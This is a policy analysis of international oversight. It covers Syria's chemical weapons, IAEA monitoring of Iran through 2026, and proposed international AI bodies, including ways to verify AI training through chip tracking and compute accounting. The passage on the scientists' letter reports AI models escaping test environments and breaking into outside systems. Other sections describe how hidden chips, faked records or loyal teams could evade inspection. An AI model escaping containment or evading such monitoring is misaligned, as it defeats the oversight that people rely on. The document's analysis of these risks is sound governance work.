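On 21 August 2013, during Syria's civil war, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a group of Damascus suburbs. They killed hundreds of people; the United States put the toll at more than 1,400. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under threat of American air strikes, after Russia and the United States had agreed on terms. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and ships had taken the last of them out of the country by June 2014.

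OPCW inspectors could check and remove what Syria had declared, but they soon found gaps and contradictions in the declaration, and samples from some sites contained traces of undeclared agents. Syria amended the declaration many times. In April 2014, before the last of the declared chemicals had left the country, helicopters began dropping barrels of chlorine on rebel-held towns. The treaty forbids using chlorine as a weapon but doesn't require states to give it up, because it has so many ordinary uses. In April 2017, sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun.

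A joint UN-OPCW team blamed the Syrian government for that attack. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate in November 2017. The OPCW's members then assigned the organization's own staff to identify attackers, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. The United States bombed a Syrian air base in 2017, and bombed chemical sites with Britain and France in 2018. President Bashar al-Assad fell to rebels in December 2024, and the new government has let inspectors look for what he hid.

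The removal of 1,300 tonnes of chemicals probably spared Syrians much larger attacks. But the Syrian government, which was fighting for its survival, kept part of its arsenal and still had a powerful ally on the Security Council.

Syria, which had no Additional Protocol with the IAEA, also hid a nuclear reactor from the agency. The IAEA did not know of the building until Israel bombed it in 2007. Inspectors found traces of uranium at the site the following year, and Syria refused to let them return.

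### The 2015 agreement with Iran

The IAEA has scrutinised Iran more than any other country in its recent history. In 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. The IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions. The IAEA later concluded that Iran had run a coordinated programme of weapons-related work until the end of 2003.

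In July 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain, the United States and the European Union. Iran cut the number of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to about 6,000. It promised not to enrich above 3.67% for 15 years, and to keep no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process. The American government estimated that Iran would need about a year to make enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months.

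The inspection terms went well beyond the Additional Protocol, which Iran also agreed to apply. Inspectors could visit Natanz daily, watch the workshops that made centrifuge parts for 20 years and follow uranium from the mine for 25. The agreement also set a deadline for disputes over undeclared places:

1. Iran and the IAEA had 14 days to settle the matter between themselves.
2. If they failed, a commission of the eight participants had seven days to decide, and five votes were enough. The United States, the European Union and its three big members of the time could therefore outvote Iran, Russia and China.
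3. Iran then had three days to comply.

Critics objected that 24 days was long enough to remove small equipment. But traces of uranium are hard to clean away, and an ordinary safeguards agreement sets no deadline.

The agreement also had a way around the Security Council veto. If a participant complained that Iran was in serious breach, UN sanctions would return automatically after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so neither Russia nor China could block the return of sanctions.

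Until 2018 the IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits in the 2015 nuclear agreement. On 8 May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement and restored American sanctions. He complained that the limits would expire and that the agreement did not cover missiles. Even before the withdrawal, Iran had gained less trade than it expected because foreign banks feared the remaining American sanctions. Miller (2019) suggested that governments use export credits and guarantees to make sanctions relief prompt and meaningful in future bargains.

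### From withdrawal to war

Iran stayed within the limits for about a year after the American withdrawal, then began to exceed them. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and ended the extra monitoring. That April, after an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel, it started enriching uranium to 60%, which takes most of the work needed to reach the 90% typically used in bombs. In 2022 it removed IAEA cameras from its centrifuge workshops. Inspectors still visited the declared enrichment plants and measured the uranium there, but they no longer knew how many centrifuges Iran was making.

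Inspectors also found traces of uranium at places Iran had never declared, and Iran did not credibly explain them. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board ruled that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by repeatedly failing since 2019 to cooperate over such places. The same day Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. According to *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access* (Weiss, 2026), inspectors were due there on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day.

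According to an IAEA report of November 2026, printed by the Iranian news site Tabnak in *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), the United States struck three nuclear facilities on 22 June and Israel's attacks lasted until 24 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew its staff for their safety at the end of June. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, which insists that no state may suspend a safeguards agreement.

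In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspecting all of Iran's declared sites. Later that month, after a complaint by Britain, France and Germany, the UN sanctions on Iran returned. On 20 November the IAEA's Board demanded information about Iran's uranium and centrifuges, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement over the same day.

On 28 February 2026, American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and started a longer war. News reports differ on what the war has done to Iran's nuclear sites. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports new hits on them, while The Times of Israel's *US, European powers press Iran to end ‘stonewalling’ on nuclear site inspections* reports no major strikes on them since June 2025. Both reports could be true if the later damage was small.

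### The position in December 2026

The United States and Iran concluded a memorandum of understanding in June 2026, but they disagree about inspections under it. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*, Grossi, the IAEA's head, said the memorandum required access for his inspectors, but Tehran insisted that the key sites would stay closed until a final deal. In September the IAEA's Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. By November the talks were deadlocked, with no final deal.

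Inspectors visited only one Iranian site in the autumn quarter, the undamaged power station at Bushehr. They don't know what became of 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, an IAEA figure repeated in La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). This stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235. The IAEA's significant quantity, roughly the amount needed for one bomb, is 25 kg, so the stock would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Grossi said in June that most people believed it was still near the Isfahan plant, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*.

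The IAEA does not know exactly where the Isfahan plant is or whether it holds nuclear material, as The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) reports. Iran has also refused to show inspectors its design plans, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The IAEA therefore could not conclude in its November report that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use. This reflects missing evidence and does not establish that Iran has diverted any material.

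| | 2016 to early 2018 | Early June 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest enrichment level | 3.67% | 60% | Unknown |
| Enriched uranium | At most 300 kg of low-enriched gas | 440.9 kg at 60%, several tonnes at lower levels | Unknown |
| Inspectors at enrichment plants | Up to daily | Regularly | None |
| Watch on centrifuge workshops | Yes | No | No |
| Additional Protocol | Applied | Not applied | Not applied |

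Iran has added conditions for letting inspectors return. On 15 November its deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out access until the war ended for good and Iran's terms were met. La Nouvelle Tribune reported that he suspected the IAEA of wanting to find out how well American weapons had worked. Four days later the United States, Britain, France and Germany told the Board that Iran was "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). They cited Grossi's view that nothing technical prevented a return. Around the start of December Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic agency, said the IAEA could not demand inspections unless it condemned the attacks (The Jewish Press, 2026, *Debunking Iran’s Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall*). Grossi has told the Board, in general terms, that armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate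 international law.

### Did oversight fail in Iran, or did governments destroy it?

Supporters of the strikes argue that oversight had failed. Iran had hidden plants before, obstructed inspectors for years and enriched uranium far beyond any plausible civilian need. The Jewish Press argues in an editorial that the reason for the strikes was the 440 kg stockpile and Iran's refusal to account for it. This is partly right, because Iran had failed to explain the uranium at undeclared sites, but inspectors were still measuring its declared stock, and the 440.9 kg figure comes from their measurements.

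Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, says that blaming his country for the loss of monitoring reverses cause and effect, according to Iranian state outlet PressTV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). The dates partly support him. The strictest monitoring ended after the United States left the agreement, and visits to the enrichment plants ended when the bombing started. But Iran chose to enrich to 60% and remove the cameras, and it is now choosing to keep inspectors out. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that Grossi told the Security Council in October that access was a legal obligation.

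On balance, the evidence better supports the second explanation of why oversight collapsed. From 2016 to 2018 Iran was under tight limits that inspectors could check. The limits held while Iran received sanctions relief in return and broke down after the relief stopped. Some would have expired anyway, the main ones by 2031, so the agreement was a temporary solution.

By 2025 inspection was no longer restraining Iran. Inspectors could report that its stock of enriched uranium was growing, but no government had found terms on which Iran would reduce it. The strikes went further than inspectors could, destroying or badly damaging Iran's known enrichment plants. Grossi said in October 2026 that the IAEA had seen no attempt to rebuild them. But the strikes also caused other governments to lose track of enough material for about ten bombs.

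Iran's fear that inspectors' findings would help an attacker may be a pretext, but it has some basis. Inspectors had been visiting the plants that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. Foreign intelligence services knew the plants' locations anyway, so inspection probably added little to the danger. Even so, another government with something to hide may conclude that it is safer not to declare a plant.

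## What kinds of international body have been proposed for AI developers?

Proposals for an international AI body range from a register of security incidents to a worldwide ban on training larger models. Only the ambitious ones would restrain American and Chinese developers from building more capable systems, and both governments would have to agree to them.

The designs differ in whom the body oversees, what it requires or forbids, who inspects, what happens after a breach, and why a reluctant party would join.

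### Containment standards and an incident register

On 13 October 2026, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called in an open letter for an international body to oversee AI systems capable of cyberattacks. According to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, the body would set industry-wide containment standards and keep a register of significant security incidents, which should eventually become public. Developers would at first keep frontier models on machines disconnected from outside networks, under independent oversight. The signatories want developers to adopt strict containment immediately, while governments work towards a more formal regime.

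The letter followed several incidents in which AI models escaped poorly isolated test environments and broke into other organisations' systems, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) had warned in March that rapid progress on global rules might become politically feasible only in a crisis. These incidents fell well short of a catastrophe, and the scientists' request is also modest, since it mainly concerns containing models rather than stopping companies from making them more capable.

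Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter. He has argued that the incidents mostly reflect engineering failures rather than a threat to human existence. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* reports that the letter describes some of the incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", which partly matches his view. But incident registers are well suited to engineering failures. American pilots have been able to report safety problems confidentially to NASA since 1976, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. An AI company has more to lose from a report than a pilot does, so the register would probably need similar protection for companies that report, or a legal duty to report.

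Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, says the EU's AI Act is sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. The Act binds companies that sell in Europe, but it has much less power over a model that a company is still testing in another country. Several of the incidents happened during tests.

### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries rather than companies. National regulators would license and inspect developers, and the IAIO would check whether each country's regulation met an agreed minimum standard. A country without enough experts could ask the IAIO to monitor its developers directly.

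Countries that fail certification would face trade restrictions, a form of conditional market access. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. A country would join to keep its access to these markets.

Trager and colleagues borrow from existing bodies, including the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards and audits national regulators. In May 2021 the US aviation regulator found that Mexico's did not meet ICAO standards. Mexican airlines could not add flights to the United States until September 2023, which gave them a strong reason to want their regulator to improve.

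Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* argues that aviation is a better model for AI than nuclear weapons, because governments restricted access to nuclear technology from the beginning, while AI is already part of daily life. This is a good argument about AI products in wide use, but it is less convincing about the development of frontier models. A government may well hope to gain a military advantage by letting its AI companies take risks, while it has no such reason to tolerate unsafe airliners.

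National regulators deal with the companies, so foreign inspectors do not need to enter frontier laboratories. This makes the plan easier to accept for states worried about industrial secrets. However, the IAIO has to rely on regulators whose governments may want their own companies to beat foreign competitors.

Many countries also seem unlikely to give up American or Chinese AI. Trager and colleagues propose making enforcement a condition of certification. A country that kept trading freely with an uncertified state would lose its own certificate, so states could avoid enforcing the rules only by acting together. Whether this works depends on which countries are already certified. Suppose a country does 50 units of AI trade with an uncertified United States and 30 with certified countries. It would rather lose its certificate, and the 30 units that depend on it, than its American trade.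 If the figures were reversed, it would enforce the ban. The organisation therefore needs a large bloc of members before it can put pressure on either AI power, and until then the condition could drive members away. Trager and colleagues do suggest that a small group might have to start the organisation.

The IAIO would not cover AI that a state builds under its direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence or intelligence. Trager and colleagues expect military arms control to be slower and think civilian rules could be a testing ground for it. But a government could avoid the civilian rules by moving a project into its defence ministry.

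### An agency backed by control of chips

Belfield (2024) relies on a narrower form of pressure: access to the advanced chips developers need to train frontier models. His paper, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes four institutions that could support one another.

National regulation comes first. Some governments already require companies to report very large training runs, and Belfield expects this duty to grow. A developer might have to submit a risk assessment before training begins, and later obtain approval, as companies do before launching a rocket. Regulators could also inspect data centres and decide whether a company may release a finished model. This oversight is largely preventive because the regulator can act before the model exists.

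An International AI Agency would then harmonise and monitor the national systems. Like the IAEA, it would spread the benefits of the technology and check that states keep to safeguards. Belfield proposes building it from the government institutes that already test AI models. It would begin with joint evaluations and move on to trial inspections of data centres.

The agency's penalties would come from a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which would allow only countries that complied with the agency's safeguards to import the most advanced chips. Each chip would have a unique identity in a register, and auditors would track its ownership and make random checks. Few companies can make these chips. Many steps in the supply chain have only one to three suppliers worldwide, whereas each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6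 and 59 manufacturers.

The fourth institution, a joint project of the United States, its allies and AI companies, would eventually carry out the frontier training runs itself.

China is the main difficulty. Belfield would build the chip agreement on existing American export controls, which Beijing sees as an attempt to hold China back, and Chinese companies such as Huawei already make AI chips. A defender can reply that certification, unlike the present controls, would give China access to the best chips in return for accepting safeguards. But that works only if the United States is willing to sell its best chips to a certified China, and many American politicians would oppose such sales on any terms.

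Belfield also assumes that AI progress will continue to depend on ever more computing power. He acknowledges that the case for his scenarios would be much weaker if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, removed the need for huge data centres.

### A ban on training larger models

The most restrictive design is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute is an American organisation that campaigns against building superintelligence with present methods. They define artificial superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They think it could cause human extinction and that nobody knows how to make it safe.

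A coalition led by the United States and China would run the treaty through an executive council, with a technical body to coordinate the checks. The main limits would apply to training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer uses to train a model. A developer would need no permission to use up to 10²² FLOP. The coalition would have to approve and monitor training that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and the treaty would forbid training above 10²⁴ FLOP.

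| Training compute (FLOP) | What it corresponds to |
|---|---|
| 2 × 10²¹ | GPT-2 |
| 10²² | Approval and monitoring begin |
| 10²⁴ | The ban begins |
| 4 × 10²⁴ | DeepSeek-R1 |
| 5 × 10²⁴ | gpt-oss-120B |
| 2 × 10²⁵ | GPT-4 |
| 10²⁶ | Reporting threshold in the US executive order of 2023, since revoked |

The ban would begin at a twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Developers could keep using existing models but could not train new ones with that much compute or more. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous system, and because better algorithms will let developers build more capable systems with the same amount.

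To enforce the limit, governments would find existing AI chips, register new ones and move large groups of them into monitored sites. Nobody could keep more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside these sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their top speed for 8-bit arithmetic, they perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They would pass the monitoring threshold in a week but need about two years to reach the ban threshold, so a hidden group of that size isn't very dangerous at first.

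The hidden chips become more dangerous as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third every year. After four years it would be 81 times lower, and the hidden chips could train a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ operations today in about nine days. The draft therefore restricts research as well as training. It would forbid work that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify, with exceptions for specialised applications such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the forbidden work, so investigators could rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence.

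Many readers will object to a treaty under which governments monitor scientists, and Scher and colleagues accept that it could help authoritarian rulers. They answer that the present course is worse because a handful of people might control a superintelligence. This is persuasive only to someone who thinks superintelligence is fairly likely to arrive soon. Anyone who doubts that would be accepting a definite loss of freedom to guard against a remote danger.

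The draft also controls only training, and Scher and colleagues warn that once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to control its use as well, which is more intrusive. In the incidents that prompted the scientists' letter, existing models were already breaking into outside systems, and a treaty that covered only new training would leave those models running.

The restrictions would last until the dangers had passed, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting them once researchers have a several-year record of solving safety problems and an internationally monitored global project is in place to develop AI cautiously. They accept that the political will for the full treaty does not yet exist, so they also offer a staged version that starts with transparency and confidence-building.

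### Countries that stay out

A ban on superintelligence fails if one capable country ignores it. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, someone else would catch up in perhaps two years. So the treaty has to restrain states that never signed it.

The coalition would start by denying them chips and chip-making equipment, then move to diplomacy, visa bans and sanctions. If these failed, members could use "other means at their disposal to disrupt, slow, or impede" the work. Those means could include sabotage and military attack, which are not forms of preventive oversight.

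Critics can fairly object that the ban would then depend on the kind of preventive force that most international lawyers reject. A state outside the treaty breaks no promise by training a large model, and it may believe the model is safe. Scher and colleagues use a 10% chance of human extinction to argue for a halt, which makes the problem worse because a feared harm that large can seem to justify almost any war.

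The best reply is that force would rarely be necessary. A country that can't buy or make advanced chips has no quick way to train a frontier model, and few governments would defy the United States and China together. This is convincing for small and middle-sized states, but not if the United States or China withdraws, because both have nuclear weapons and neither could safely bomb the other's data centres.

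The draft by Scher and colleagues also lets countries keep their chips, so that people can go on using existing AI. They concede that a government that decided to break the treaty might therefore need little time to build a dangerous system, whereas rebuilding the industry after a full dismantling might take a decade or more. The milder rule leaves less time for sanctions to work, which makes the use of force more likely if a country cheats.

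### Non-proliferation, verified limits and monopoly

A 2024 study by Emery-Xu and colleagues compares three broad arrangements for governing powerful technology. Under non-proliferation, the countries that have a technology keep it and stop others from getting it. Under verified limits, the leading countries restrict themselves too and accept checks. Under an international monopoly, only a joint body may develop the technology.

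They see a strong precedent only for non-proliferation combined with rules on use. Belfield's chip agreement is the AI proposal closest to that combination. It could keep terrorists and reckless governments from getting frontier AI, but it does less to prevent accidents in the leading countries, where most frontier developers work.

The draft treaty on superintelligence is a case of verified limits, and history counts against it. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that major powers have never clearly restricted the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute, and nothing else obviously does what advanced AI might do for an army. Supporters of a ban can answer that earlier weapons mainly threatened the enemy, whereas a government that expected superintelligence to kill its own citizens would not give up an advantage by forgoing it. This difference is real, but it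 matters only if leaders believe the danger is that great, and Scher and colleagues say that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025.

Like the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946, an international monopoly would make inspection simpler, since any large training run outside the joint project would be a breach. But whoever controlled the project would control the most capable AI in the world. Belfield's partnership is a partial version, limited to the United States, its allies and selected companies. He argues that it could be safer and more legitimate than projects run by a single state or by large technology companies. China would probably see it as an American project with more members, and Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries to the last of the partnership's five phases. He can reply that fewer separate projects would mean less racing among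 allies and fewer parties to a later deal.

### What the United States and China might accept

The table sets the four designs side by side.

| | Scientists' letter | IAIO | International AI Agency and chip agreement | Draft superintelligence treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it oversees | Developers and testers of cyber-capable AI | Countries, through their civilian AI rules | Countries and their frontier developers | All states, developers, chip owners and some researchers |
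| What it requires or forbids | Containment; incident reports | Minimum national standards | Safeguards on frontier training; chip registration | No training above 10²⁴ FLOP; no research towards superintelligence |
| Who inspects | Independent overseers | National regulators, whom the IAIO checks | National regulators and the agency | Coalition inspectors and national intelligence services |
| What follows a breach | Left to governments | Loss of markets and chips | Loss of chip imports | Sanctions, then disruption |
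| Why a reluctant party would join | Fear of further incidents | Trade | Access to chips and shared benefits | Fear of extinction; assurance about rivals |

For the United States and China, the bottom row is the hardest to fill. An international body could offer little that either country needs, so each country's inducement would have to come mainly from the other's restraint. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier development is the rational choice for each. Their second article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, proposes verifiable, independently auditable constraints on how companies develop and deploy frontier AI.

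Whether restraint is rational for a country depends on what it expects from winning the race alone. These invented scores show how good each outcome is for one of the two countries.

| Its own choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | −3 |
| Race, if a lone winner is still in danger from its own AI | 2 | −1 |
| Race, if a lone winner gains a lasting advantage | 4 | −1 |

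If a lone winner would still be in danger, the country should hold back as long as it sees more than a two-thirds chance that its rival will do the same. If winning brings a lasting advantage, racing is better whatever the rival does, so a promise of restraint alone can't be relied on. Audits can change this. For example, if they catch half of all violations and the violator loses 3 points each time it is caught, the payoff from racing against a rival that holds back falls from 4 to 2.5. Restraint is then the better choice if the chance that the rival holds back is above 80%.

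Martin and Kelly's conclusion is sound if leaders fear the technology, or if a violation is likely enough to be found and punished. It does not hold for a government that expects to win safely and go unpunished. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, also believes a pact can work without trust, provided it has shared warning signs and enforceable brakes.

War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* considers a more limited agreement, in which each of two countries declares in advance any training run above a set size and lets the other monitor it. Both could continue developing AI with less fear of a surprise. The article points out that a country confident of a long-lasting lead would have no incentive to join, since the warning would mostly help its rival, so both countries would have to be unsure of staying ahead.

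A limit on both countries can also favour the one that is ahead when it begins. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal on the pace of development that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten to slow China's development to get a deal that limits both countries. The threat gives China a reason to bargain, but also a reason to become independent of American technology, which would make the threat less effective.

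## Could inspectors tell what an AI developer is doing?

Inspectors could use existing methods to find an AI developer's large data centres and count the chips in them. They could not yet prove what those chips were computing if a capable government wanted to hide it, and they might never notice a small research project. So a limit on very large training runs is much easier to check than a ban on research.

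### What leaves a trace

AI chips are the easiest part of AI development for inspectors to track, because so few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Scher and colleagues, who drafted the superintelligence treaty, would have inspectors record each new chip at the factory and follow it to its data centre. China's growing chip industry makes this harder, and inspectors would also have to find the millions of chips already sold.

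Large data centres are hard to hide because of their size and power use. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need about 70 megawatts before cooling. A hundred need only 70 kilowatts, which an ordinary commercial building can supply. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore recommend tracking chips rather than relying on searching for secret data centres. Inspectors would count the chips at each declared site and install cameras to make sure none left.

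It is harder to tell what the chips are doing. With the methods of 2025, training a model moves far more data between chips than running a finished one for users, so inspectors could hinder training by limiting the connections. In one of Scher and Thiergart's examples, 128 chips have fast links to each other but only a very slow link to the outside. These chips can answer users' questions but can't efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would need physical access to set this up, but they wouldn't have to see the developer's code.

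Code, experiment logs and meeting notes show what a developer meant to do, and its staff can say whether those records are accurate. Inspectors can also test the finished model, but they have to be sure it is the one the developer uses. Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of testing models is still at an early stage.

### Why uranium is easier to account for

Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, but according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), inspectors of AI capabilities have nothing equivalent to count or measure. An inspector can weigh uranium without the skill of the engineers who enriched it, but judging what a model can do takes abilities comparable to the developer's.

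The same chips can do permitted and forbidden work. This is also true of centrifuges, which can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb. But inspectors can tell how far uranium has been enriched by testing a sample, and they may find traces of the work in the plant's dust years later. A chip used for a forbidden training run carries no such traces afterward and looks just like one that has been answering customers' questions.

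Software is also easy to copy. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so inspectors can't detect it by checking for missing inventory, as they can when someone steals plutonium from a plant. The copy fits on a few storage drives, so they have little chance of finding it later. They need to catch forbidden training while it is under way.

Inspectors can, however, keep accounts of chip time, a method called compute accounting:

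unexplained chip-hours = chips × hours − chip-hours of work that inspectors have checked

A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Suppose inspectors can confirm what the chips did for 95% of that time. The other 360,000 chip-hours, at a realistic 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, come to about 5 × 10²³ FLOP. Two months of unconfirmed use would reach 10²⁴ FLOP, where the draft treaty's ban begins. With 100,000 chips, an unconfirmed 1% would be enough to reach that threshold in a single month. Small measurement errors cause the same problem at large plutonium plants.

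### Six layers of verification

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, studied how rival states could check each other's large-scale AI work. Their report is a RAND working paper without formal peer review. It draws on published research and on 18 interviews with specialists in fields such as computer security, hardware and international relations. They divide the inspectors' job into four tasks:

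1. Confirm that the developer's account of what its chips did is true.
2. Confirm that the work it describes follows the rules.
3. Confirm that the chips in known data centres did no other large-scale work.
4. Confirm that nobody has a large hidden collection of chips.

A cheater needs to defeat only one of these checks, so the system is about as good as its weakest part. Baker and colleagues propose six layers, each of which could in principle cover all four tasks by itself.

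| Layer | What it could detect | What it depends on | Ready now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Undeclared programs, data or models, through signed records of the chips' work | Chips that nobody can secretly alter | Early versions exist, but a state could probably defeat them |
| Taps on the network | Traffic between chips that doesn't match the declared work | Devices that both sides trust, and a way to analyse the traffic | No |
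| Power and heat sensors | More work than the developer declared, or a different kind | Good estimates of normal power use, and trusted computers to repeat samples of the work | No |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that staff know about | Someone who knows and will talk | Yes, with uncertain results |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions and admissions | Whether people can lie convincingly | Yes, with uncertain results |
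| National intelligence | Hidden sites, purchases and projects | The agencies' access, and whether others believe their findings | Yes, with uncertain results |

Inspectors could learn the most from the chip layer, because the chip itself would record what it ran. This layer also has the worst security problems. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 weaknesses in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after the chip leaves the factory. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

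Separate devices avoid some of this expense, since technicians could attach them to chips already in use. Under the sensor layer, the developer would save copies of its model at intervals during training. Inspectors would repeat a randomly chosen stretch of the training on a computer both sides trusted and check whether they got roughly the same result. They would then use power meters to check whether the declared work accounted for the electricity the chips had used. Researchers still have to work out how to recognise records a developer has faked to pass such a test.

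The three layers that are ready now all depend on people, and a small, loyal team could defeat all three. Suppose each layer has a 40% chance of exposing a secret project. If those chances were independent, there would be a 78% chance that at least one layer exposed it. If the team's loyalty made the layers all succeed or all fail together, the chance would still be 40%.

Inspectors enforcing the draft treaty would also have to catch smaller violations than most of these methods are meant to find. Baker and colleagues designed their layers for work that uses thousands of chips for several months. Even two thousand chips running for two months perform about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the amount at which the treaty's ban begins.

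In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) also outlines workable ways to check international agreements, though he sees severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in weapons and other mobile devices. He argues that research done now would make later inspections cheaper and less of a security risk. Scher and Thiergart think most methods need years of development, but that inspectors with enough physical access can often do without them. These positions are compatible, because a state that wants strong evidence soon has to accept many foreign inspectors in its data centres, and better devices could later replace some of their work.

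### Which IAEA tools carry over

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, goes through 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate a state's nuclear programme and looks for an AI equivalent of each. She asks how hard the equivalent would be to build, whether it would need cooperation between governments, who would want it and how soon it could start. Many of the IAEA's tools measure nuclear material. The ones that don't are easier to adapt, and three of them show the range:

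| IAEA tool | Possible AI version | Feasibility | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database of public information | Collection of company announcements, research papers, patents and chip shipping data | High | Needs nobody's permission |
| Voluntary reports by states | Extra disclosures by developers about incidents, outside audits and safety tests | Medium | Depends on companies' willingness |
| Itemised list of nuclear material at a plant | Confidential list of the chips and other hardware in a data centre | Low | Needs an international body that can demand it |

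The IAEA's database automatically gathers news, scientific articles, social media posts and other public material twice a day. Analysts, each responsible for certain countries, then confirm or discard the entries. An independent research group could build something similar for AI without waiting for a treaty. The leading AI companies already voluntarily publish regular descriptions of their models' abilities and risks.

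These ratings measure how easy each tool would be to set up, not how much inspectors would learn from it. The easiest tool would probably reveal the least about a secret project, because it collects only information that has become public. Inspectors would learn much more from the hardware list. Its rating is low for political reasons, since data centre operators already know what equipment they have.

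Krawec credits much of the IAEA's success to comparing several sources of information, and the same method would work well for AI. A developer's hardware list is more believable if it agrees with the chip maker's sales records and the site's electricity bills. The developer would need help from people in other organisations to fake all three, any of whom might reveal the deception.

### How long the hidden chips would take

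The draft treaty rates an H100, of which anyone could keep 16 outside monitored sites, at 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, or roughly 10¹⁵. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40% of that speed:

16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second

At that rate, the chips take about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring begins, and about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, where the ban begins. Scher and colleagues estimate a week and two years because they assume 50% utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast.

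The treaty sets a lower limit for further training of existing models than its main limit, at 10²³ FLOP. Sixteen chips would reach 10²³ FLOP in about six months, so a small hidden group could break this rule more easily than the main one.

The next table applies the same speed to larger groups of chips. The last column gives Scher and colleagues' informal, untested judgement.

| Chips | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Could inspectors find them? |
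|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | With great difficulty |
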